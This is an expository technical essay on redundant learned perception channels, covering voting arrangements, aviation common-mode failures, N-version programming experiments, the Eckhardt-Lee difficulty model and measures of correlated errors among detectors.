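# Diversity and correlated errors among redundant learned perception channels

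## Redundant channels and the assumption that they fail independently

Redundancy means giving a system several ways to do the same task, so that the task still gets done when one of them fails. Engineers use it when they cannot make a single part reliable enough. A large passenger aircraft carries several flight control computers, several sources of electrical and hydraulic power, and several sensors for quantities such as airspeed. Developers of aircraft and cars now want machines to recognise runways, pedestrians and other traffic from camera, radar or laser data. They mostly use neural networks, which learn from examples, to do this. A single network errs far more often than aviation rules allow for a critical function. An obvious proposal is to run several networks side by side, as aircraft do with computers. Whether that works depends on how often the networks fail on the same inputs.

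A channel is one complete path from sensor input to output that can do the task alone. In perception, the output might be a list of the objects ahead and their positions. Such a channel can fail to report an object that is there (a miss) or report one that is not (a false alarm).

Redundant channels produce several outputs, and some device has to turn them into one. A comparator checks whether two outputs differ by more than a set amount. If they do, it can raise a warning or cut the output off, but it cannot tell which channel is wrong. A voter takes three or more outputs and passes on the one that most channels share or, for a number such as altitude, the middle value. If three radio altimeters read 200, 205 and 500 feet, the voter passes on 205 and the bad reading does no harm. If a second altimeter then fails, the two remaining readings disagree and have no middle value, and the Boeing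 777's flight computers discard both.

### Misses against false alarms

A system that combines perception channels needs a rule for how many of them must report an object before the system does. Such a system is usually called k-out-of-n, meaning that it has n channels and works when at least k of them work. To report an object that is present, a 1-out-of-2 system needs a report from at least one channel, a 2-out-of-2 system needs reports from both, and a 2-out-of-3 system needs reports from any two.

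Say that each channel misses a real object with probability m and raises a false alarm with probability f. Say also, for now, that the channels have failure independence: the probability of a joint failure, in which two or more channels fail on the same input, equals the product of their separate failure probabilities. A 1-out-of-2 system then misses with probability m², because both channels have to miss. Either channel alone can set off a false alarm, though, and that happens with probability 1 − (1 − f)², or roughly 2f. A 2-out-of-2 system has the reverse pattern, with about 2m for misses and f² for false alarms. With 2-out-of-3 the probability of a miss is 3m² − 2m³, and the same formula with f in place of m gives the false alarms. For m = f = 1 in 10,000:

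| Arrangement | Misses a real object | Raises a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1-out-of-2 | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 2-out-of-2 | about 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 2-out-of-3 | about 1 in 33 million | about 1 in 33 million |

1-out-of-2 voting reduces misses but increases false alarms, which are also hazardous because they can make a car brake hard on a motorway. Keeping both errors low requires a third channel.

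The case for redundancy rests on the figure of 1 in 100 million, which assumes that the channels fail independently. Suppose two channels each fail once in 10,000 inputs. Over 100 million inputs, channel A fails about 10,000 times. If channel B's failures are unrelated to A's, B fails on about one of those 10,000 inputs. In general, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), and independence means that P(B given A) = P(B).

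If channels A and B each fail on 1 in 10,000 inputs and their failures are independent, both fail on 1 in 100 million inputs. If B instead fails on 1 in 100 of the inputs where A fails, both fail on 1 in a million, which is 100 times the independent rate. If B fails on every input where A fails, both fail on 1 in 10,000, the same rate as A alone, so B adds no protection. Each channel's own failure rate is the same in all three cases, so testing the channels separately cannot distinguish them.

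### Why identical copies do not protect against a design error

A common-mode failure is a joint failure with one shared cause. Identical copies are a fair defence for parts that wear out, because a crack in one pump does not crack the other. Software does not wear out, and Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023) point out in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* that identical copies of a program given identical inputs provide no protection against a fault in the program.

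The Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*, written by experts from the Brazilian, European, US and Canadian aviation authorities, describes how a development error can make redundant components fail together. A development error is a mistake in the requirements, design or implementation. It is present in the certified product from the start but has no effect until some combination of inputs, internal state and environment, usually an unanticipated one, triggers a fault. The fault may have no effect outside the component, or it may stop the component from doing its job, which is a failure. If three copies of the component meet the same combination, all three fail. This also matters legally, because the airworthiness rules for large aircraft forbid any single failure, however improbable, from having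 a catastrophic result, and the authorities' guidance counts development errors among the possible causes of a common failure.

Ashmore and colleagues collect cases in which redundant channels failed together. The Ariane 5 rocket of 1996 carried two inertial reference systems, the units that track a vehicle's motion, with identical hardware and software. A number grew too large for the software to handle, and the active unit shut itself down, as its designers had intended. The backup had shut down a moment earlier for the same reason, and the rocket was lost. In June 2020, all three primary flight control computers of a China Airlines Airbus A330 failed almost together as it touched down in Taipei. The crew lost the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes, braked by foot, and stopped about 30 feet short of the runway's end. The A330 case is more worrying for anyone who trusts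 a long record, because the software had supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles with no other failure of the kind.

### Dissimilar computers in the A320 and the 777

Aircraft makers respond with dissimilar redundancy, in which several channels do the same task with deliberately different designs. The Airbus A320, in service since 1988, has two types of flight control computer. Thomson-CSF built the Elevator and Aileron Computers (ELACs) around a Motorola 68010 processor, and the Spoiler and Elevator Computers (SECs) use an Intel 80186. Each computer has a command channel, which calculates the order to the control surface, and a monitoring channel, which checks it. Airbus wrote separate software for the two channels of each computer type, four programs in all.

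Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris explain in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* that when the results of command and monitoring diverge significantly, the computer cuts its own links to the outside and a standby computer takes over. In the notation above, each computer is a 2-out-of-2 arrangement, which guards against wrong orders but causes more shutdowns. The set of computers is then close to 1-out-of-n, because any one of the four computers that can control pitch is enough to fly the aircraft. The SECs also have simpler software by design, because fewer functions leave less to go wrong.

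Traverse and colleagues, all Airbus engineers, regard the use of dissimilar computers as fully justified by service experience. On one A320 flight, the air conditioning failed and the temperature rose. Both ELACs dropped out because their batch contained a component that could not stand the heat, but the SECs kept working. On an A340, an odd failure of a single hardware component temporarily disabled all three primary computers. Both failures were in hardware, so they are good evidence for using different parts but hardly any evidence about using different programs. Airbus has also found that as the number of component suppliers shrinks, two design teams that choose parts separately are increasingly likely to pick some of the same ones, so the teams now agree in advance to choose different parts.

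*Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers* (Yeh, 1998) describes triple redundancy in all the aircraft's hardware: computing, electrical power, hydraulic power and communication. The 777 has three identical primary flight computers, each with three "lanes" that use an Intel, a Motorola and an AMD processor respectively. FlightGlobal reported that all the lanes do the same calculations and that a failed lane shuts down without disabling the others.

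Accounts of the 777's software conflict. Ashmore and colleagues write that different teams developed the program for each lane, all in Ada. Hill's *Comments on aspects of Mary Schiavo's book "Flying Blind, Flying Safe"* (1997) says that Boeing first planned to use three programming languages but, after long study, settled on one common Ada source compiled for the three processors. Hill's account is preferable because he was chief engineer for the 777's embedded software. It also fits the reasons Yeh gave, in a passage quoted by Bernd, a contributor to a pilots' forum. In Boeing's experience, errors most often came from requirements that were wrong or misread. Close contact between the engineers who write the requirements and the people who write the code catches many such errors, but dissimilar software prevents that contact because the teams have to stay apart. Boeing had already tried separate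 teams on an earlier project, the 7J7. According to Ashmore and colleagues, those teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that they lost most of their independence.

If Hill is right, a mistake in the common source code reaches all nine lanes, and the different processors and compilers protect only against mistakes in the processors and compilers themselves. Boeing accepted this in exchange for fewer mistakes in the source. That is a reasonable trade-off, but it makes the 777 a poor precedent for arguing that dissimilar programs fail independently. The A320 is not much better, because Airbus developed all four of its programs to the strictest standard of the day and treated the differences between them as an extra precaution. Ashmore and colleagues note that neither manufacturer claimed any particular figure for the benefit of dissimilar software, and that the software standard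 DO-178C includes a warning that engineers cannot usually measure the degree of protection. The multiplication that turns 1 in 10,000 into 1 in 100 million applies to hardware that breaks at random, and civil aviation has never relied on it for design errors.

### The A320 lost near Perpignan

Voting can also fail because of faults in the sensors. On 27 November 2008, an A320 on a check flight at the end of its lease crashed into the sea off Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. An A320 has three angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that measure the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. When that angle grows too large, the wing stalls. The BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, found that ground staff had rinsed the aircraft with water three days before the flight without protecting the sensors as the procedure required. Water got into two of them and froze in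 flight, and both vanes stuck at nearly the same angle while the third still moved freely. Because the two stuck sensors agreed, the aircraft's computers rejected the correct reading from the third.

The crew then slowed down at low altitude to check the automatic stall protection, which was using the frozen readings and did not act. The vote was not the only cause, since the BEA also faulted the decision to improvise the test at such a low altitude, and the stall warning did sound. Still, the accident clearly shows how a common-mode failure affects a 2-out-of-3 system. The majority is right when one sensor is bad, but when two go bad in the same way, the system does worse than if it had used the third alone. The dissimilar computers did not help because they all used the same three vanes.

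### Learned channels

A learned channel computes its output with a trained neural network. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the outputs match the correct answers on a large set of examples. The developers then usually freeze the weights and copy them into every vehicle. The weights do not wear out. If the network misses a pedestrian in one image, it will miss the pedestrian every time it receives that image, and so will every copy, apart from small rounding differences between processors. This is a development error in the authorities' sense, but a code review will not find it because no engineer wrote the mistake into the code.

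When such a channel is said to fail once in 10,000 inputs, the randomness is in which inputs it receives. Let F_A be the set of all inputs on which network A is wrong. The failure probability of A is the probability that an input from F_A occurs, and networks A and B fail together when the input lies in both F_A and F_B. Their failures are independent if that overlap has probability P(F_A) × P(F_B). For two copies of one network, the sets are identical, so both copies fail together with probability 1 in 10,000, the same as for a single network. For two different networks, the probability of the overlap has to be measured. It may well exceed the product, because some inputs are hard for almost any network that a given development process would produce. Reliability theorists describe this with a difficulty function, which gives, for each input, the probability that a network drawn at random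 from that process fails on it.

Two copies with separate cameras receive slightly different inputs, which might offer some protection. Ashmore and colleagues call this data diversity and think it is limited because the sensors sample the same situation.

Two collisions in Phoenix in December 2023 show how shared software can cause separate vehicles to make the same error. A self-driving Waymo car struck a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle across a turn lane and a traffic lane. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car struck the same pickup. In its recall report of February 2024, Waymo attributed the collisions to software that wrongly predicted the towed vehicle's motion because the pickup and the tow truck persistently pointed in different directions. The fault was in motion prediction, which estimates where a detected object will go next,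 rather than in perception, and the two cars were not redundant channels of one system. But the second car had its own sensors and arrived at a different moment, and it still made the same error because it ran the same software. Waymo therefore had to update its whole fleet, rather than repair one car as it could have done for a worn part.

Proposals for redundant learned channels rely more on dissimilarity than Airbus or Boeing did. The aircraft makers first worked to remove errors from each program, then added differences as a safeguard. Learned channels still err often, so the very low error rate has to come from combining them, and the overlap between their errors has to be quantified. Developers can vary the random seed, architecture, training data, sensor, or training objective. Which of these differences, if any, make the channels fail independently?

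## Why separately developed versions fail on the same inputs

In N-version programming, which dates from the 1970s, several teams write programs, called versions, from one specification. The versions run in parallel on the same inputs, like redundant perception channels, and send their outputs to a voter. Engineers expected teams that worked separately to make different mistakes, so that the correct versions would outvote a faulty one.

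"Independent" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse. Separate development means that the teams do not talk to each other or see each other's code, while failure independence describes how the finished versions behave. Separate development does not guarantee failure independence, just as two pupils in separate rooms may both get question seven wrong because the question is hard.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity* that developers vary the people, methods and tools in the hope of getting different programs that will fail on different inputs. But the programs may turn out alike, or they may differ and still fail on the same inputs, and only differences in their failures make the system safer.

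### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately developed programs fail independently. They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification and asked them to write a program that decides from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other and answered their questions by e-mail.

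Nine versions from Virginia and 18 from Irvine passed an acceptance test of 200 random cases. Each version got its own set, because a common set would have removed the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 versions on one million random inputs. For each input they compared 241 results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests, and they counted any discrepancy as a failure.

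Six of the 27 versions never failed, and even the worst failed on slightly less than 1% of the inputs. From each version's failure rate, Knight and Leveson calculated that two or more versions would fail together on about 126 of a million inputs if their failures were independent. In the experiment, this happened on 1,255 inputs. Exactly two versions failed on 551 of those inputs, three failed on 343, and eight failed on two. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. Similar teaching within one university does not explain the excess, because all the common faults involved versions from both universities.

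Shared mistakes explain part of the excess. The experimenters found 45 faults (mistakes in the program text), and about half of them involved two or more versions. For example, the program had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. Some students tested whether the angle at one of the points was zero and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. This mistake caused one version to fail on 231 inputs and another to fail on 37 of those same inputs.

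Versions can share a fault and still rarely fail together. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their versions, but it made more than one version fail on only eight inputs. Conversely, many joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) traces these failures to inputs that sent each failing program down a path that computed the wrong function.

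### The defence of N-version programming

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, the technique's leading proponent, and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, rejected the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics' main complaint was that students working without a prescribed method had produced casual classroom programs, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that their versions were much better than the UCLA versions with published failure rates. In Kelly's experiment, single versions failed on 27% of the test cases and groups of three on 20%, compared with 0.07% and 0.004% for Knight and Leveson's 27 versions. Knight and Leveson concede that the comparison is a little unfair, because Kelly may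 have picked difficult cases.

The critics also pointed to a later UCLA experiment with six versions, in which only one identical pair was among the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance. But a voter compares the versions' outputs, and the UCLA researchers had not reported how often the versions failed together, so their results could not show that the versions failed independently. The specification also ran to 64 pages and prescribed the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ than Knight and Leveson's students had.

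The best evidence in the dispute came from a larger experiment that NASA led. Teams at four universities wrote 20 versions, and the researchers ran them on 921,000 inputs. The versions again did not fail independently. Knight and Kelly both co-wrote the paper on the experiment, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991).

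Two of the objections still hold. The versions were short, at most about a thousand lines, and students wrote all of them. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one application they had tested. Professional teams with a stricter process may fail together less often, but the critics had no data for this. Voting still helped in the experiment, where groups of three failed about 17 times less often than single versions. Their failure rate was about 40 in a million, compared with the roughly one in a million expected if failures had been independent.

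### Eckhardt and Lee: some inputs are harder than others

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee at NASA worked out a general reason for joint failures in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They imagine all the versions that one development process could produce and draw one at random. The difficulty function θ(x) is the probability that this version fails on input x. If a tenth of all possible versions would fail on x, then θ(x) = 0.1. Inputs also arrive at random, with probabilities that depend on how people use the system. A randomly drawn version therefore fails on a random input with probability p = E[θ], where E[ ] is the average over those inputs.

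Now draw two versions separately and hold the input fixed. The choice of one version does not affect the choice of the other, so both fail on x with probability θ(x) × θ(x). For a random input, the probability that both fail is the average of this, E[θ²]. The variance of θ measures how much the difficulty differs between inputs, and by definition Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Since E[θ] = p, it follows that

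P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ).

The term p² is the probability that both versions fail if their failures are independent. The variance of θ is never negative, and it is zero only when θ is the same for every input that can occur. So two versions from one process fail independently only if all inputs are equally hard. If some inputs are harder than others, both versions fail with probability greater than p², even if the programmers did not copy each other or misread the same sentence.

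Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two similar coins under conditions that vary. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under the other. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the coins were independent, both would land tails in 25% of tosses. The actual figure is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 26%, although neither coin affects the other.

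The effect is small for the coins because 0.4 and 0.6 are close together. In perception, difficulty may vary a thousandfold between a pedestrian in daylight and one half hidden at night. Suppose that 99% of inputs are easy, with θ = 0.0001, and 1% are hard, with θ = 0.1. Then

p = 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0011

P(both fail) = 0.99 × 0.0001² + 0.01 × 0.1² ≈ 0.0001

If the two versions failed independently, each with probability p = 0.0011, they would fail together with probability p², or about 0.0000012. The true rate of joint failure is about 83 times as high, and nearly all the joint failures occur on the hard 1% of inputs. The error correlation ρ, the Pearson correlation between the two versions' failure indicators (1 for a failure, 0 for a success), is only 0.09. But because failures are rare, even this small correlation raises the probability that one version fails, given that the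 other has, from 0.0011 to 0.09.

Adding versions improves reliability less than it would if the versions failed independently. In an example by Eckhardt and Lee, a single version fails on two in 10,000 inputs, and the goal is a majority vote that fails less than once in a billion. Five versions would be enough if failures were independent, but it takes seventeen when inputs vary in difficulty in the way they assumed for illustration. If more than half of the possible versions fail on some inputs, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong on those inputs. In one of their examples, reliability is best with seven versions and declines beyond that.

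### Littlewood and Miller: two different processes

The result above is for two versions from the same process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allow each version to come from a process of its own. On input x, a version from process A fails with probability θA(x) and a version from process B with probability θB(x). At a fixed input both fail with probability θA(x) × θB(x), and averaging over inputs gives

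P(both fail) = E[θA θB] = pA pB + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance is positive when the same inputs tend to be hard for both processes. If A and B are the same process, it becomes the variance, which is Eckhardt and Lee's case. It can be negative when inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, and versions from the two processes then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood reached the same conclusion in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, using a model of redundant hardware.

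*The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (Baudry and Monperrus, 2014) credits Kelly with the distinction between random and forced diversity. With random diversity, separate teams work as they please and any differences arise by chance. With forced diversity, the project requires differences, for instance by prescribing different algorithms. Eckhardt and Lee's model describes random diversity, where independent failures are the best one can expect on average. Only forced diversity can do better, which is the theoretical case for using it.

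The size of the improvement depends on how much the two processes' hard inputs overlap. In the table below, 1% of inputs are hard for each process, θ takes the same two values as before, and the overlap varies.

| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Both fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| All (one process) | 1 in 10,000 | 83 times more often |
| One in ten | about 1 in 100,000 | 8 times more often |
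| One in a hundred | about 1 in 830,000 | the same |
| None | about 1 in 4.8 million | 6 times less often |

If the two processes have no hard inputs in common, joint failure falls to about 2 in 10 million. If they share even a tenth of their hard inputs, the rate rises back well above the independent prediction. The rate matches that prediction only if the hard sets overlap no more than two random sets of the same size would.

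Versions developed in different ways can still be likely to fail on the same inputs. The student who forgot the 180-degree angle could have done so in any programming language. But Ashmore and colleagues cite a study by van der Meulen and Revilla of more than 36,000 programs from a programming website, in which versions were more diverse when they were written in different languages. C programmers, for example, got a certain kind of loop wrong more often than Pascal programmers did. Ashmore and colleagues also report that, in this study, combining versions helped less as the versions became more reliable. This fits Knight and Leveson's conjecture that testing removes the unusual mistakes of individual programmers and leaves the ones that many people make. Aviation would combine only very reliable channels, so it may benefit less from combining them.

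### Trained networks as versions

Neural networks fit Eckhardt and Lee's assumptions better than students do. Training starts from random weights and usually presents the examples in random order, and a random seed determines both. If developers change only the seed, they draw another version from the same process. θ(x) is then the share of seeds whose networks get x wrong, and anyone with enough computing power can estimate it by training a few hundred networks. The draws are independent, which nobody could guarantee for 27 students who may have consulted the same geometry book. Two networks that differ only in seed therefore cannot, on average over seeds, fail together less often than independence predicts. How much more often they fail together has to be measured.

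One problem in applying the formula to learned channels is deciding what counts as the development process. Suppose two companies build pedestrian detectors with different architectures but train them on the same public collection of labelled images. If "the process" means whatever any company might do, the detectors are not independent draws from it, because they share training data, and the formula does not apply. If it means "training on this collection", the draws are independent again, and any gap in the collection appears as high values of θ for both companies. The definition needs to include everything the channels have in common so that Littlewood and Miller's covariance accounts for the shared gaps. Another problem is selection after training. If developers train twenty networks and keep the two with the best scores on the same validation images, those two are no longer a random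 pair. Knight and Leveson avoided this by giving each version its own acceptance test.

The development process determines how difficult each input is, but the variance of difficulty also depends on how often each input occurs, which the vehicle's operators decide. If the same two networks from one process are moved to a region where 10% of inputs are hard instead of 1%, they fail together on about 1 input in 1,000, ten times as often as before. Yet their joint failure rate drops from 83 times the rate expected under independence to about 10 times. If all the inputs were hard, the failures would be exactly independent, and both networks would fail together on 1 input in 100. Failure independence is therefore a poor goal in itself. The vehicle's safety depends on the rate of joint failure, which can be high even when failures are independent.

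Eckhardt and Lee also assume that each input is drawn independently, but a camera on a moving car records the same half-hidden pedestrian in dozens of successive frames. Littlewood and colleagues handle a similar problem in nuclear protection systems by treating the whole course of an incident as a single "demand" on the system. The equivalent for a perception channel would be one whole encounter with a pedestrian, from first sight until the car has passed. Counted this way, a test set has far fewer inputs than frames.

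### Averages and particular pairs

Both formulas describe the average over all the pairs that the processes could produce, but a manufacturer installs only one pair. *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems* (Popov and Strigini, 1998) starts from this limitation and models specific pairs instead. Eckhardt and Lee also note that two particular versions can fail on entirely different inputs even if their process obeys the formula, just as two heads in two tosses do not prove a coin biased.

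Knight and Leveson's data include examples of both extremes. They counted how often each Virginia version failed together with each Irvine version. If the two versions failed independently, their expected joint failure rate would be the product of their individual failure rates.

| Virginia version | Irvine version | Failures of each in a million inputs | Joint failures expected | Joint failures observed |
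|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.3 | 323 |
| 3 | 20 | 2,297 and 936 | 2 | 325 |
| 7 | 14 | 71 and 1,368 | 0.1 | 71 |
| 6 | 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 11 | 15 |
| 7 | 22 | 71 and 9,656 | 0.7 | 0 |

Students wrote versions 6, 8, 20 and 22 from the same specification under the same rules. Version 8 failed only on inputs where version 20 also failed, so version 20 would have been worthless as a backup for version 8, although version 8 would have been useful as a backup for version 20. Versions 6 and 22 look independent, since they failed together 15 times, which is well within chance variation from the expected 11.

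A developer of learned channels could sensibly exploit this spread by training many networks and choosing a pair that rarely fails on the same inputs. This requires enough recorded failures to tell whether a pair's low overlap is real or due to chance. Every vehicle carries the same pair, so a worse-than-average pair makes the whole fleet worse than average.

### Code from language models

Language models can write new versions of a program from written instructions at almost no cost, which has revived interest in N-version programming. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) revisited Knight and Leveson's question with models in place of students. They took 224 programming-contest problems, leaving out those that nearly every program solved or nearly every program failed. Twelve models wrote solutions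 in five programming languages, with three styles of instruction and five attempts at each combination. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed three basic tests, much as Knight and Leveson had used an acceptance test.

For each pair of programs, the study compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected if each program's failures fell at random among the tests. The difference averaged 2.04 standard deviations, and about 66% of pairs deviated significantly from independence. With the study's ten ordinary tests per problem, this score cannot exceed 3, even for two programs that fail exactly the same tests. The average of 2.04 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.7 among programs that failed at least one test. On extreme inputs, such as the largest size a problem allows, the share of pairs that deviated significantly rose to 72%.

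The comparison assumes that all tests are equally hard, which Nogueira and colleagues list as a limitation. By Eckhardt and Lee's argument, unequal difficulty makes versions fail together, so the score should include it. But the score cannot separate a weakness that the models share from a test that is simply hard. To tell these apart, the researchers read about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of considering only a grid's overall dimensions when the answer depended on how its values were arranged.

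Repeated attempts by one model are like networks that differ only in seed, and their failures overlapped more than those of different models. A majority vote of five programs from the same model achieved 24% of the improvement that independent failures would have brought. Mixing models raised this to 44%. Asking the models for unconventional solutions, a simple way to try to force diversity, made almost no difference. Overall, voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91.

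The study is limited as evidence about perception because contest problems have exact answers, which images often lack, and because the twelve models did not include the largest ones available. Its result for the best pairing, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, is still relevant to any voting system. The pair reached a reliability of 0.97, compared with 0.98 for GPT-OSS alone, because the weaker model's votes hurt reliability more than its different mistakes helped.

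## Measuring shared errors and the data needed to show independence

Eckhardt and Lee's formula predicts that two networks from one process will fail together more often than p², but how much more often has to be measured. Littlewood and colleagues warn that assessing the actual dependence between versions is hard. One reason is that good channels so rarely fail together that counting their joint failures takes a very large amount of test data. Another is that researchers measure shared errors in several ways, and two networks can look nearly independent on one measure while failing together a hundred times more often than they would if their failures were independent.

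### Five measures from one table

Suppose networks A and B each decide whether each of the same 1,000 images contains a pedestrian. A is wrong on 100 images, B on 200, and both on 80.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 780 | 120 | 900 |
| A wrong | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Here, A and B fail together with probability 80/1,000 = 0.08, which is four times the 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 expected if their failures were independent.

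The error correlation ρ takes the difference between these two numbers and divides it by the standard deviations of the two failure indicators:

ρ = (P(both fail) − pA pB) / √(pA(1 − pA) × pB(1 − pB)) = (0.08 − 0.02) / (0.3 × 0.4) = 0.5

It is 0 when failures are independent and 1 when the networks fail on exactly the same inputs.

Error consistency, κ, comes from Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, who wanted to compare the mistakes of neural networks with those of people. It starts from the observed overlap, the share of inputs on which both networks are right or both are wrong. Here that is (780 + 80) / 1,000 = 0.86. Two accurate networks agree on most inputs whatever they have in common, so Geirhos and colleagues subtract the overlap that independent networks with the same accuracies would show. For accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 this expected overlap is 0.9 × 0.8 +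 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. They then divide by the largest excess possible:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.86 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.46

The numerator of κ is always twice that of ρ. The two measures are equal when the networks are equally accurate, and κ is closer to zero when they are not. Geirhos and colleagues avoid ρ because statisticians have found correlation unsuitable as a measure of agreement. That matters less for redundancy, where ρ is used directly to calculate the probability of joint failure.

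The remaining two measures are coverage and certainty. Coverage is the share of inputs on which at least one network is right, which equals 1 minus the joint failure probability. Certainty is the share on which every network is right. In the table, coverage is 0.92 and certainty is 0.78. The next table shows all five measures for A and B, for an independent pair with the same accuracies, and for a pair in which B fails on every input where A fails.

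| Measure | A and B | Independent | B fails wherever A does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint failure probability | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Error correlation ρ | 0.50 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Error consistency κ | 0.46 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Coverage | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Certainty | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

In the last column, B is worthless as a backup for A, yet neither ρ nor κ comes near 1, because neither can reach 1 unless the two error rates are equal. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, make this point about κ and warn against interpreting its value without the accuracies. Certainty rises as the errors overlap more, so a high value may mean only that the networks are alike.

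Klein and colleagues also interpret κ using a model in which B copies A's result, right or wrong, on some share of the inputs and otherwise succeeds or fails by chance at its usual rate. If the two networks are equally accurate, κ and ρ both equal the share that B copies. Real networks do not copy each other, but the model makes it easy to work out how ρ affects joint failure.

### Coverage and certainty for object detectors

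The table above needs one verdict per image, but detectors report many objects in each image. A verdict of "wrong" would treat a detector that finds nine of ten pedestrians like one that finds none. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, count by object instead. For each image, they list every real object and every false alarm that any detector raised. A detector gets an entry wrong if it missed the real object or raised the false alarm. A report counts as finding an object if the class matches and the area shared by the two bounding boxes is at least half of the total area they cover. An image's coverage is the share of entries that at least one detector gets right, and its certainty is the share that all detectors get right. Nagao and Machida average both measures over all images.

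In their example, an image contains a person, a bicycle and a dog. Two detectors find the person, one of them also finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. If errors are counted by image, both detectors failed, so coverage and certainty are both 0. Counting by object instead gives a coverage of 2/3 and a certainty of 1/3.

Coverage and certainty bound what any voting rule can achieve, because for each entry a rule can only choose among the answers the detectors gave. If every detector is wrong about the dog, the rule has no right answer to pick, so the system cannot be right more often than coverage allows. If every detector is right about the person, there is no wrong answer to pick, so the system is right at least as often as certainty. Choosing a different voting rule, such as unanimous voting instead of 1-out-of-n, can therefore change how often the system is right by at most the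 difference between coverage and certainty.

The bounds assume that a rule accepts or rejects reports without altering them. A rule that averages box positions could exceed the upper bound, since two boxes displaced to opposite sides of a pedestrian may both count as wrong while their average is right. Nagao and Machida did not test such rules. The bounds also do not apply to mean average precision, the usual score for detectors, which measures something different. One of Nagao and Machida's detectors, running alone, had a coverage and certainty of 0.81 but a mean average precision of 0.52.

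Coverage by object can rise when a detector makes an additional mistake. Suppose the detector that found the bicycle also reports a pedestrian where there is only a shadow. The list now has four entries, and the other detector is right about the shadow because it reported nothing there, so coverage rises from 2/3 to 3/4. Certainty reflects the mistake by falling to 1/4, but a developer who chose detectors by coverage alone could end up favouring detectors that make more false detections.

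The list has to work this way because nobody can count the places where a detector correctly reported nothing. The "both right" cell of a two-by-two table therefore can't be filled in for false alarms, so ρ and κ can't be calculated by object. For misses, all five measures work because the real objects form a fixed set, and each detector either finds or misses each one. A safety engineer would want to measure misses and false alarms separately anyway, because 1-out-of-2 voting fails when both detectors miss the same object, and 2-out-of-2 voting fails when both report the same false alarm.

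### From error correlation to joint failure

Solving the definition of ρ for the joint failure probability, with both channels failing at the same rate p, gives

p_system = p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p_system is the probability that a 1-out-of-2 system misses. For a good channel 1 − p is practically 1, so p_system ≈ ρp + p². The copying picture leads to the same result. On a share ρ of inputs B copies A, and both fail with probability p. On the rest they fail separately, and both fail with probability p².

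For p = 0.0001, the term p² is 0.00000001, and almost any correlation makes ρp much larger.

| ρ | Joint failure probability | Compared with one channel | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.00006 | 1.7 times better | 6,000 times worse |
| 0.01 | 0.000001 | 99 times better | 101 times worse |
| 0.0001 | 0.00000002 | 5,000 times better | 2 times worse |
| 0 | 0.00000001 | 10,000 times better | the same |

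Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured a correlation of about 0.6 between the most different networks in their experiments with small images. At that value, adding a second channel cuts the failure rate by less than half. If each channel fails with probability p = 0.0001, a correlation of 0.01, which most scientists would round to zero, lets the second channel cut the failure rate by a factor of about 100, compared with 10,000 if the channels were independent. To get most of the benefit of independence, ρ has to be about as small as p. When failures are rare and equally frequent, the chance that B fails given that A has failed is roughly p + ρ, so at ρ = 0.0001 B may fail on only about two in 10,000 of A's failures.

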